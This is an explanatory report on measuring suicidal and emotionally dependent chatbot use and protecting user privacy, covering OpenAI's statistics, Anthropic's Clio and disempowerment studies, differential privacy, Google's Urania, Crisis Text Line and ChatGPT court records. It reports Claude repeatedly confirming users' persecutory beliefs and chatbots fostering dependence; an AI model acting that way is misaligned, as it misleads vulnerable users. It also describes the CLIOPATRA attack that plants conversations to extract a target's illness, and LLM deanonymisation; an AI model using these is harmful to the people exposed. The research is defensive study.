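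Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and problematic use covered excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. Unlike classifiers, questionnaires can detect effects that people never mention to the chatbot, but they depend on honest and accurate answers.

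People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end of the month, showed more problematic use, and socialised less. This finding attracted the most attention, but the researchers had not randomly assigned how long people used the chatbot. People who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more, so at least part of the relationship may be due to isolation leading to heavier use. The relationship was also modest, with differences in time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed.

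The assigned versions had smaller and less intuitive effects. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. For the engaging voice, the difference in dependence was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Heavy use seemed to cancel these advantages. Participants who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics.

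Even these comparisons are harder to interpret than the random assignment suggests, because they adjust for time spent, which the assigned voice may have affected. People assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If the engaging voice increased dependence by keeping people talking for longer, the adjusted comparison would partly conceal that effect.

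The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants were on average slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year might account for both changes. Few participants resembled the people who cause most concern. The average score for dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and average use was just over five minutes a day. The trial is reasonably informative about moderate use by ordinary adults over a month, but it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night for a year.

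### What OpenAI has published since

The research initially had little effect on the product. The safety researchers proposed encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The proposal stalled for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. OpenAI had added break reminders by October 2025. The MIT lab later found that a newer model responded much better in simulated mental health crises, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

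Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives the main results of OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But many of those conversations might have ended anyway. To measure the reminders' effect, OpenAI would have to compare these conversations with similar ones without a reminder.

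New figures on suicidal users are harder to find. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests based on simulated conversations, but it did not update the prevalence rates. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those results describe the chatbot's behaviour, not changes in how common suicidal conversations are.

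The audience has since grown, and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports 1.2 billion users in October 2026. If they all use ChatGPT weekly and the 2025 rate still holds, about 1.8 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It is a large assumption that the rate has held, because the chatbot, its users and perhaps the detector have changed over the past year.

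Within days of the original announcement, a former head of product safety at OpenAI responded in an essay for the *New York Times*, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He called the statistics a small step but objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons needed to judge whether things were improving. He wanted OpenAI to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety problems. Platformer welcomed the release and hoped for updated data within six months or a year.

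OpenAI had partly anticipated this criticism. It said in the October 2025 announcement that its taxonomies and methods would continue to change, so later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Statisticians have a routine way of dealing with this problem. For one month, OpenAI could run the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations, publish both rates and use the difference to connect the two series. It would not need to keep old conversations or search them again. OpenAI already publishes other safety statistics for fixed periods, such as the 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation that its *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026.

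A more serious weakness is that OpenAI has not described any independent test of its prevalence rates, although clinicians it consulted reviewed its definitions and rated the chatbot's replies. The company also has reasons to be wary of a higher number, since a California court has combined a group of mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. English health officials publish which police forces failed their completeness check and how much of the population the remaining data cover. An equivalent disclosure by OpenAI would include the full case definition, the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of labelled conversations used to calculate them. This would not identify any user, but an independent body would still need access to some of the conversations to verify the error rates.

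## Anthropic's Clio: analysing conversations without human readers

Checking OpenAI's figures would mean reading some of its users' most private conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described Clio, a system for studying conversations without showing them to an analyst. Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", uses language models to summarise conversations and group similar summaries. The analyst sees only a description of each group and its size. Clio can also find subjects that nobody thought to look for, whereas OpenAI decided in advance which harms to measure and built a detector for each.

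### How Clio processes a conversation

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and includes many of the instructions for the models. Suppose Maya tells Claude that she has wanted to die since she lost her job at a bakery in a small town.

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation in a sample, such as what the user is asking for. Its instructions are to write at most two sentences and to omit names, places and other identifying details. Maya's conversation might become "The user asked for support with suicidal thoughts after losing a job."
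2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. One person who raises the same subject a hundred times therefore cannot form a cluster alone.
4. A more capable model receives a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and some similar ones from outside it. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to omit private information.
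5. A final model, the auditor, scores each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

Clio also groups the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and then look at narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

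Anthropic used conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans and left out business customers. It relied on its privacy policy, which allows it to study aggregated and anonymised usage. In Europe, such a policy would be a weak legal basis for analysing conversations about health.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test the whole process, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the model that wrote the conversations, which tended to avoid such subjects.

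Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety software had flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left one out. Clio greatly reduces how much people have to read, but someone still has to compare the summaries with the original conversations to check their accuracy.

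In the privacy test, the auditor scored 5,000 conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counted as containing private information. After the first summary, the share fell to about 1.5%, and no final cluster description scored below 4.

Finding no leaks is limited evidence, because the final stage produces far fewer descriptions than there were conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, the figure Tamkin and colleagues used in their cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would yield about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is statistically compatible with a true leak rate as high as 6%.

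The result also depends on the auditor. It correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, but Anthropic had created the bad examples by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions. The test therefore measures how well the auditor notices the kinds of details its designers had in mind. The scale measures how identifiable a person is, not how sensitive the subject is, so a description of suicidal users can score a perfect 5.

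### When results can lead back to an account

These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. In a safety investigation, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts and then read flagged conversations. Anthropic found and banned a network of accounts this way. The accounts were producing spam for search engines, and no single conversation would have revealed the network.

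Tamkin and colleagues disclose all this and say that Anthropic does not penalise accounts automatically on the basis of clusters alone. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that employees have no access to raw conversations, but this assurance covers only particular purposes. The same software can therefore produce aggregate data for a researcher and identifiable data for an investigator. Which it produces depends on Anthropic's settings and internal rules, which Anthropic can change.

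Mental health is close to this boundary. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning conversations were for safety, and the model's instructions gave potential self-harm as an example of the second-highest level, which "likely needs review". Tamkin and colleagues do not describe using Clio to find or contact suicidal users, but nothing in the technology would prevent it.

### How often people turn to Claude for emotional support

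In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called affective conversations, meaning personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs. These included coaching, counselling, companionship, relationship advice, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from that April. According to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*, 2.9% were affective, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

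A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users. If 90 programmers each started 20 conversations a week and 10 lonely people each started three, 1.6% of the conversations would be emotional, but 10% of the users would be having them. ForkLog described the popularity of emotional support as overstated in its headline, but the figures cannot show that without a count of users.

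Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that the study also found longer counselling or coaching sessions occasionally turned into companionship. This is relevant to dependence because a user may not have been looking for a companion at the start. But the finding describes change within a single conversation, not over months of use.

The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that a later Anthropic analysis found about 6% of one million conversations sought personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these. The two studies used different categories, so the increase from 2.9% to 6% does not show that emotional use doubled.

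### Distorted beliefs, dependence and vulnerability

Anthropic's most relevant study of harm is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. They also rated how vulnerable users were, how attached they were to the chatbot, how much they relied on it, and how far they treated it as an authority.

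The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. In one cluster, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to safety. Maya's third evening would probably qualify, but a conversation with someone fleeing a violent partner might too. This figure is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, which is also a share of weekly users rather than of conversations.

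The researchers sometimes found signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had acted on them. In another 0.018%, users typically regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Both figures are probably too low, since users who regret taking Claude's advice may not return to say so.

The published check on the ratings is fairly lenient. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figure therefore provides little evidence about whether the model correctly identifies severe cases, which are the ones behind the headline rates.

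The study is even less informative about how common suicidal talk is. To learn what vulnerable users were going through, the researchers had Claude classify 562 cluster descriptions covering 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, or about 56 conversations per description. A description that mentions suicidal thoughts does not show whether five or fifty of its conversations included them. The results suggest that most of these conversations had no explicit sign of self-harm and that passive suicidal thoughts were more common than active ones, but the data are too coarse to calculate a rate.

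The analysis of reliance has the same weakness. It describes users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and became distressed about message limits. In roughly a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support seemed to have collapsed. As with OpenAI's logs, the study cannot establish whether the reliance or the collapse came first.

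### Why the studies could not follow people over time

Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. If Maya talked to Claude on three evenings, they would have seen three unconnected conversations and could not have told that she was getting worse. In OpenAI's study of emotional use, researchers could follow people over time because they kept account codes, but this gave users less privacy.

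Anthropic looked for a trend in the whole population. It keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

The cause is unclear. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For example, as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about mistakes, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. The rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it.

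Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, except when they had visibly acted on Claude's advice or judgement and regretted it. A company that relied on user ratings to detect this kind of harm could therefore mistake it for good service.

### How the method has changed

Anthropic's 2024 system started with an open question and clustered conversations without preset categories. In the disempowerment study, one model screened out irrelevant conversations, a stronger model rated the rest on fixed scales, and the system then clustered descriptions of what it had found. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The study's method is closer to OpenAI's, but adds clustering to show what kinds of conversations each rate covers.

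Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and outside researchers have begun to use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but they saw only clusters and totals. The Oxford team studied users' feelings, and its early results link a warmer Claude to more positive users, though they do not show whether one caused the other.

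Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the original tests of Clio covered only the topics of conversations, so they did not validate questions about users' emotional states. It strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. One reason is that Anthropic instructs the model to prefer cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff find abuse but can make ordinary conversations sound alarming.

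The wording of a question also affects the results. If researchers ask what was wrong with Claude's response in every conversation, the model will report a fault every time unless it can answer "nothing". Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams tried out their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations, which cover different topics.

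Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. If Maya asked for help with a job application and then mentioned that she wanted to die, Clio might group her conversation only with others about job applications.

Oversight has become stronger. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

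### What minimum sizes do to rare and local harms

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious. Suppose that a new online challenge leads to 300 conversations about self-harm in a week when a chatbot has 100 million conversations. A random sample of one million would contain about three of them. If the minimum cluster size were 50, Clio would discard those three or merge them into a broader group, which is what Anthropic now does with groups that are too small. The challenge would have to lead to about 5,000 conversations for the sample to contain about 50.

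A provider could instead screen all 100 million conversations for self-harm and cluster only those that match. All 300 would then be available, enough to form a cluster. Under the 2024 paper's cost assumptions, the screening would cost very roughly $32,500, which a large provider could afford. But the provider would have to run a mental health detector over every user's conversations, including those of people who have never mentioned mental health.

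Even full screening would miss a very local pattern, such as eight students at one school encouraging one another to self-harm, because they would fall below almost any sensible minimum group size. Clio also did not support analysis by place when Anthropic introduced it, which protected small communities but prevented local warnings like those South Yorkshire's suicide surveillance can provide. A safety investigation without minimum group sizes might find the eight students, because staff could see small groups and identify accounts.

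Hiding small groups does not fully protect privacy either. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low user frustration and 29% with medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. English health statisticians suppress a second number to prevent such subtraction, but Anthropic treats such a deduction as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, organisation or small group.

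### Differential privacy

Unlike Clio's safeguards, differential privacy sets a precise limit on what an outsider could learn about Maya. It guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the chance of any published result. The analyst achieves this by adding random noise.

Let D be a dataset that includes Maya, and D′ the same dataset without her. A method of analysis M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one person and every set of possible results S:

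Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so Maya's presence can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the published figure therefore learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data, whatever else they know about her.

A provider can add noise from the Laplace distribution to a weekly count of suicidal users before publishing it. The distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. If each user counts at most once and ε is 0.1, the scale is 1 / 0.1 = 10. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14, and 95% of the time the noise is between −30 and 30.

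For a count of 1.2 million, this noise is trivial, and far smaller than the detector's own errors. But if the true count is 8, the noise makes the published figure useless. It would usually fall between −22 and 38, with a 22% chance of being zero or less.

Without the limit of one contribution per user, Maya's three conversations would each add one to the total. Removing her conversations could then change the total by three, and the provider would need three times as much noise to give her the same protection.

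Repeated publication weakens the guarantee, because someone can average out the noise across many releases. Under the basic rule, the epsilons add up. Fifty-two weekly counts, each with an epsilon of 0.1, give a total of 5.2 for someone who could appear in all of them. Since e^5.2 is about 181, the guarantee then allows some sequences of results to be up to about 181 times as likely with Maya's data as without it.

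A provider could keep the total epsilon for the year at 0.1 by using a much smaller value each week. The standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 735, but that is only 0.06% of 1.2 million, so national totals can be protected with little loss of accuracy. Breaking them down by county would not use up more epsilon if each user belonged to only one county, but even the original standard deviation of 14 would make the count seriously unreliable for a county with 40 cases.

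Differential privacy protects only what the provider publishes. The provider still holds Maya's conversations, so its staff, a hacker or a court might obtain them.

### Google's Urania

Adding noise to a number is simple, but there is no obvious way to add it to a paragraph of text. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Research, solved this by making the text depend only on noisy counts of keywords.

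Like Clio, Urania groups similar conversations, but its clustering algorithm is differentially private. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model writes the summary using only those keywords.

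For Maya's cluster, the keywords might be "suicide", "job loss" and "support". The bakery could appear only if "bakery" was on the list and enough other people had mentioned one. Clio depends on a model following the instruction to omit such details, whereas Urania's guarantee holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version and ran it and Urania on public chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics the simplified Clio found also appeared in Urania's summaries. The epsilons below are totals for all of Urania's steps.

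| Privacy setting | Total epsilon | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Without any noise, Urania kept 91% of the topics, so most of the loss came from the privacy protection rather than from using keywords. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, but they suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation. This is a serious gap for health surveillance, because the missing topics might include a new harm.

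An epsilon of 5 is also not very strict. Urania needs about as much for a single analysis as a year of weekly counts uses in the example above. The guarantee also covers each conversation rather than each person, so if Maya has three conversations in the data, her protection is weaker, with an effective epsilon of up to 15.

A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's remaining summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because a few common keywords produce a more focused summary. But when the judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

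*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study by Google, describes Urania as a way to analyse the text prompts that people write when they create or edit images. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer differentially private method and uses Urania as one of its baselines.

### Attacks that plant conversations

Anthropic's original privacy test assumed that nobody was trying to extract information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what a determined attacker could do. The attacker knows a few facts about the target and submits conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make the system repeat the target's private details in the cluster's description. An abusive partner who knew Maya's age and some of her symptoms might try this to find out what she had told the chatbot.

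The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed artificial medical conversations into 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew only each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their illness. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models and in 81% when it ran on Alibaba's Qwen models. An educated guess without Clio's output was right 22% of the time.

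A more cautious attacker answered only when the output clearly named an illness. With Claude models, this attacker answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. This is worse for those people than a vague suspicion, because the attacker can be confident in the answer.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Real studies of Claude use even more conversations. Even so, a 2% success rate would be a serious failure if the system's operator had promised to protect everyone in it.

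Across four families of models, the attack produced 163 descriptions that revealed an illness, and Clio's auditor rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them a perfect score, often because they contained no names or places, and it treated age, gender and symptoms as general information. Those details can identify someone when combined. Anthropic's test with inserted private details had not exposed this weakness.

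Urania resisted the attack better than Clio. At an epsilon of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, because some of the illnesses in the summaries were noise. At 50, the protection was much weaker, and the confident answers were always right with Qwen. Both values are far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so these results are little guide to how Urania performs at stricter settings. Kairouz also helped create Urania, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the weaknesses in Clio do not depend on that comparison.

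Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August 2026 appendix, it called such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider would not know when Anthropic was collecting a sample or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled, form a large enough cluster and get past human reviewers.

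Annamalai and colleagues disagreed, replying that the Imperial College audit had not tested for an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. They also cited evidence that malicious groups already send chatbots very large numbers of automated messages.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for occasional studies of general use, because the target's conversation must be in the sample and the attacker cannot arrange that. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each has a one in 400 chance of being included. But a provider that screened every conversation for suicidal talk, to catch rare harms, would lose this protection. Maya's conversation would almost certainly be included, in a much smaller pool of similar ones, and the attacker would know the subject in advance.

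A provider that only wants to count suicidal users can avoid much of the danger by not publishing free-text descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues think fixed labels, such as those OpenAI uses to study ChatGPT, give an attacker less information, although a rare combination of labels can still single someone out.

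## Chat records released as de-identified: Crisis Text Line and the ChatGPT logs in court

An analyst using Clio sees only descriptions of groups of conversations. Two other organisations have let outsiders work with what people wrote, after removing names and other identifying details. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shared data with a company it owned that was building customer service software. OpenAI handed over 20 million ChatGPT conversations under a court order.

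### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line was the majority shareholder in Loris.ai, and Nancy Lublin was the founder and chief executive of both. Loris used the charity's data to develop AI that helps customer service staff judge the mood of a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The charity hoped that Loris would bring in money. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes an old post in which the charity asked, "why sell t-shirts when you can sell the thing your organization does best?"

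A former volunteer started a petition against the practice in 2021, but it had only about 250 signatures at the end of January 2022, INTO reported. Politico published an investigation on 28 January. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the charity and Loris to stop sharing and profiting from the messages, according to Today USA Tech News' *Crisis Text Line ends controversial relationship with for-profit AI company* (2022). On 31 January the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

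People who contacted the helpline had formally agreed to the sharing. When they first asked for help, they received a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure. The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data With For-Profit* reports that ethics and privacy experts doubted whether people in severe distress could fully consent. Their doubt seems justified. Someone who wants to die tonight is unlikely to read 50 paragraphs about data, and may fear that refusing would end the conversation. The charity could have asked again a few days later, in two sentences, and used only the messages of people who said yes. Many would not have replied, but developing customer service software doesn't require messages from everyone who contacted the helpline.

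The charity said in its defense that it handled the data securely and had removed anything that identified people. It also cited the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had once called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied that the praise came from a 2018 letter about sharing data with academics, and was based on a discussion with the charity rather than a technical review, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022).

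EPIC (2022) had supported academic research with aggregate or scrubbed data, but said that commercial use of crisis messages crossed an ethical line, however thoroughly the charity had scrubbed them. If EPIC is right, better software for removing names would not have made the sharing acceptable, because the problem was its commercial purpose. The researcher danah boyd, a founding board member who had agreed to the arrangement, later accepted that it was wrong. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd added that the charity had shared no data with Loris since a change of leadership.

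In Crisis Text Line's later account, Trujillo (2025) says that the charity's goals had been public, that it required the data to be returned or deleted, and that it made no money from the arrangement. But the charity had hoped to make money, and deleting the messages might not remove what Loris's software had already learned from them.

### The two HIPAA methods

Outsiders can't tell from words such as "scrubbed" and "anonymised" how much an organisation has removed. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, defines de-identification more exactly, with two methods that a chatbot provider can adopt voluntarily.

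Safe Harbor requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email and web addresses, social security numbers, account numbers, photographs of the face, most places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year. The 18th is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the person from what remains.

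Expert Determination relies on judgement instead. Someone with suitable statistical training must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, whether from the data alone or in combination with other available information. The expert must document the analysis. The data can still include a date or a town, and the expert can consider any restrictions on who sees them.

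Both methods are easier to apply to tables than to conversations. Deleting one column of a hospital table removes every patient's name, but software has to search a conversation for names, and some of them, such as Grace, Will and May, are also ordinary words. If 20 million conversations contained one name each and the software caught 99% of them, 200,000 names would remain.

Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, notes that Safe Harbor often removes context that a model needs to learn to recognise suicidal talk. Keeping that context under Expert Determination leaves unique "fingerprints" in the text, which a language model might use to identify the writer. The expert's task is also harder than with a table of ages, sexes and counties, because an expert can count how many people share each combination in the table, but nobody has such a count for everything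 that people mention in conversation.

Suppose Maya writes, "I'm 24 and I lost my job at the bakery this year. My twin sister is getting married and wants me to play the cello. I don't want to be here any more." The message contains no name, address, identifying number or exact date, and many people share each detail. Safe Harbor also allows the record to show her sex and state.

Combined, however, the details can identify Maya. Suppose that 40,000 women in her state are 24, and that one in 400 of them has worked in a bakery. That leaves 100 women. If one in 30 has a twin, about three remain, and if one in 50 plays the cello, the expected number falls to 0.07. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the details are unrelated.) Someone who finds a woman matching every detail has therefore almost certainly found Maya.

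The reader still needs Maya's name but might find it through her sister's wedding photographs, and a wedding guest who saw the message could recognise her without searching. A careful reviewer could delete the mentions of the bakery, the twin and the cello. Researchers could still count Maya as having expressed a suicidal thought, but the remaining text would be much less useful for studying what led up to it.

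### Removing names, preventing linkage and preventing inference

An organisation that calls its data de-identified could be promising that it has removed users' names, telephone numbers and addresses, that nobody can match a record to a user by combining its details with other sources, or that nobody can work out facts a user did not state, such as a diagnosis.

Safe Harbor mainly removes names and other direct identifiers, while Expert Determination is a more serious attempt to prevent linkage. Neither is meant to stop a reader from inferring things about someone's health. A provider that looks for suicidal users can't promise to prevent such inferences either, because it has to make them to detect those users. And if it made linkage impossible, nobody could match its conversations with hospital records.

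Linking de-identified records to real people used to take a lot of work. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. The effort this required protected most of the others. Differential privacy protects published totals but doesn't protect the messages themselves.

Language models have made it much easier to identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested a model with internet access on pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News and on participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI system interviewed people. The names it gave were usually right, and it matched work that would take a human investigator hours. Unlike older methods, which needed structured data such as film ratings, this one worked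 on ordinary text.

That does not mean the model could identify most people, since it can give no answer when its confidence is low. Forum users may also have left more public traces than someone who confides only in a chatbot. But Maya's job, sister and cello may all appear online even if her distress does not.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues tested how much a model could infer about a person from a single conversation. They took 240 profiles from an American national health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious distress. One language model played each person in a chat about their mental health, with instructions to treat personal information as private, and another played the chatbot. A model that saw only the conversation then tried to infer 21 facts about the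 person, such as age, occupation and medication.

On average, the model recovered 33% of a profile, or about seven facts, with its first guesses and 41% with three guesses per fact. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. People in serious distress exposed no more than the others. From the most revealing conversation, the model described a 43-year-old female medical practitioner with anxiety and depression who lived with her child.

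The figure for three guesses is somewhat inflated, because the distress scale had only three levels, so one of the guesses had to be right. Even a first guess could be right without much insight. For example, people who seek mental health support often have a mental health condition.

The researchers used artificial conversations to avoid exposing real people, and compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence of about nine facts per conversation in both sets, but the facts differed between the sets.

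| Fact about the person | Artificial conversations that revealed it | Real counselling transcripts that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Occupation | 45% | 26% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Region | 0.4% | 12% |

The study therefore probably overstates how often a real conversation reveals the severity of someone's depression. It may understate how often people disclose their age, sex and region, which help identify them. But counselling is an imperfect comparison, because a counsellor may ask for details that a chatbot does not.

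### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers and authors brought related cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation records to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI's policy was to erase a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all of ChatGPT's conversation records, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

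OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones. Lightcap (2025) explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that it did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI never stored their conversations.

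The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations would end on 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement that October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). If Maya lived in Ohio and deleted her third conversation in June 2025, OpenAI would still have had it that autumn. The company said that only a small, audited legal and security team could see these records.

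### The demand for 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine conversations themselves. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million and finally agreed to 20 million. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the publishers said OpenAI had agreed to produce all 20 million. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

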